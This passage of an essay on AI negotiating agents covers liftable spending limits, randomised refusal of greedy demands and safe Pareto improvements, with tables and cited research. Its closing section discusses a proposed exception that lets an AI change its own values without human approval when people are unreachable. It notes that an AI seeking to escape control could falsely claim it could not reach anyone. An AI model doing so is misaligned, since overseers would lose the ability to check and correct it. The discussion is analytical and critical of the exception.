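The last row shows what the buyer would get with no limit. A buyer who can be reached does better than one who cannot, as long as he gives in to fewer than about 29% of the sellers who don't need him to. The buyer and seller together always do better when he can be reached, because they never lose the sale. So a limit can be useful without being permanent, but its value to the buyer depends on how well he can tell a real need from a persuasive story.

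Hackenburg and colleagues' results are discouraging. If a seller's AI agent could win over buyers as often as AI systems won over opponents of a policy, the unreachable agent would earn more. A buyer defending his own money may be harder to persuade, and he could avoid hearing the seller's full plea by having his own agent forward documents and figures without the accompanying messages.

People also need to be able to use the control they nominally have over an agent. Hammond and colleagues recount how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The system's operators had one minute to override it and trusted it. Someone whose agent asks for permission a hundred times a day will probably start approving requests without reading them.

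An agent bargaining for an ordinary user should respect limits that the user sets and can lift, and should not make binding commitments on its own initiative. This gives up some bargaining power, mostly against sellers who would have yielded to an agent that nobody could overrule. The loss seems worth accepting, because a user who couldn't overrule the agent also couldn't correct its mistakes.

### Refusing greedy demands some of the time

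An agent can discourage greedy demands without refusing all of them. Suppose the buyer's agent considers $17,500 fair. If the seller insists on a higher price, the agent accepts rarely enough that the seller gains nothing on average by doing so.

| Price the seller insists on | How often the agent accepts | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17,500 | 100% | $2,500 | $2,500 |
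| $18,000 | 83% | $2,500 | $1,667 |
| $19,000 | 62.5% | $2,500 | $625 |
| $20,000 | 50% | $2,500 | $0 |

By accepting slightly less often than this, the agent makes every larger demand a losing move. It still tolerates honest disagreement fairly well. With the two standards of fairness described above, the buyer's agent would accept the seller's demand of $17,000 about 71% of the time, while two rigid agents would never make a deal.

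This policy also requires the agent to be less flexible. If its random draw determines that it should refuse $18,000, the buyer would still gain $2,000 by accepting, so a seller who can get the agent to reconsider will try. The policy also requires a good estimate of the seller's minimum. An agent that wrongly believes the minimum is $15,000 will sometimes refuse a seller who is asking for no more than half the gains from the deal.

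The policy does not end the commitment race either, because it deters only sellers who learn of it before they choose a demand. A seller who had already bound himself to $19,000, wrongly expecting every buyer to yield, cannot respond to it, and 37.5% of those sales fail. The buyer also loses when a sale fails, even though the mistake was the seller's.

### Agreeing on an exit beforehand

A limit can include an exception that both sides know about. The buyer might instruct his agent to stop at $16,000 unless the seller produces a lender's letter showing that he cannot sell for so little. This applies the second row of the table on liftable limits, and nobody has to judge whether the seller is sincere. But a seller who knows the condition can arrange to meet it, for example by borrowing against the house before the talks begin, much as Schelling's buyer could move his business to make his claim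 true. An exception is safest when it depends on something neither side can easily change, such as a court ruling or a published price index.

The two sides could also agree that any announced limit takes effect only after a day, and that if two limits clash, both lapse. Clashing limits would no longer prevent a sale, but each side would do best to announce a limit whatever the other did. A buyer who announces $16,000 gains $4,000 if the seller has no limit, compared with $2,500 for staying silent. If the seller has announced $19,000, the buyer gains $2,500 by announcing a conflicting limit and $1,000 by accepting that price. Both sides therefore announce limits, both limits lapse, and they haggle as though neither had one.

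This would serve most people well if everybody joined, but a buyer who expects to commit first would not join, because he would be swapping a gain of $4,000 for one of $2,500. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes the same obstacle in the game of chicken. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will see an agreement to toss a coin for the right of way as an improvement. A rival proposal is meant to avoid this problem by leaving each side's chances of winning unchanged.

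### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call such a change "safe" if nobody ends up worse off no matter how the negotiators would otherwise have played. In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do. Each commission can either demand the desert with an army or refrain.

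| | Second country demands | Second country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **First country demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **First country refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also leave their armies at home. The results would be the same, except that if both demanded the desert, there would be no war and each would get 1. By default neither country disarms, because an armed neighbour would overrun it.

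The two parliaments can improve on this with matching instructions. Each tells its commission to raise no army and to treat a double demand as though it were as bad as war, provided that the other parliament does the same. The commissions then face the same choices and scores as in the table, so they should choose as they would have before. But if both demand the desert, each country really gets 1 instead of −3. In the equilibrium where each side demands a quarter of the time, this raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments can see that neither will be worse off than before, even without knowing that figure or who would have won.

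For the house sale, the buyer and seller could agree that if both agents insist, the sale goes ahead at $17,500 but each agent is scored as having failed. If the agents choose at random, as in the earlier game of chicken, each side's average gain rises from $1,600 to $2,500 because every sale goes through. A buyer who is sure that the seller will yield can also accept this agreement, since he still gains $4,000 if he is right.

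The scheme requires instructions that are visible, binding and conditional on each other. It also assumes that the agents ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. It is doubtful that a language model that knows what happens to the house would play both games the same way. If it cares more about the buyer's real gain than its own score, it will insist every time, because a clash is now harmless.

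Sauerberg and Oesterheld study agreements in which two sides play a game with meaningless labels, having committed to act on the result. In one example, the worst outcome of a chicken game, a crash, improves from −9 for each player to −2. The outcome where one player wins improves from 5 and 1 to 5 and 3, which is possible because the winner pays the loser 3. The agreement does not remove the crash altogether because each player's results have to keep the same relative spacing, or the players would have a reason to take more risks.

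Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players sell an outsider a claim whose value depends on the result. Schelling's buyer used an outsider to make conceding expensive, but here the outsider helps both sides keep their bargaining positions without destroying the gain. They show that this is possible in nearly every game where the players' interests are not completely opposed. In randomly generated games, their methods, especially payments between the players, produced safe improvements much more often than earlier methods did. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies commitments that people can verify afterwards, which are less demanding.

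The two sides must still choose to take part. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists reasons an agent might refuse. Its opponents might demand more once a clash would harm them less, whether or not they join the scheme. The parties might also insist on different schemes. In the house sale, the buyer would want a fallback price of $15,500 and the seller one of $19,500. Both would prefer either price to no sale, so they would have to bargain over the fallback.

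*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) partly addresses this with programs that renegotiate. Each program makes its usual demand, and if the demands clash, both move to a better outcome. The paper identifies conditions under which each side prefers to take part. In his agenda, DiGiovanni acknowledges that these conditions assume a lot. The parties must commit simultaneously, expect no punishment from those who stay out, and be able to verify what the other's program would have done in circumstances that never arose. He adds that one of the published programs offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

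Even defining a fair test for inflated demands is difficult. Suppose the seller's agent asks for $18,000 whether or not the buyer has joined the scheme. Joining seems to have cost the buyer nothing, but the agent might have asked for only $17,500 if it had known from the start that the buyer would stay out. In that case, the possibility of the buyer joining raised the agent's demand. Researchers disagree about whether a buyer should object to this.

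These schemes can also conflict with human control. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. One safe Pareto improvement requires the AI to adopt an additional goal that matters slightly more to it than its original one, so that opponents threaten the new goal instead and carrying out the threats does less real harm. If a war had cut the AI off from everyone who could approve this change, the AI could not make it. He suggests an exception for this kind of change when consulting people is impossible.

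The exception would leave the AI to decide both points itself when nobody could check its judgment. An AI that wanted to escape control would have a reason to claim it could not reach anyone. DiGiovanni also reports that current models mostly reason poorly about these schemes, even with plenty of background material. That is a reason for people to decide on any such exception before an agent needs it.
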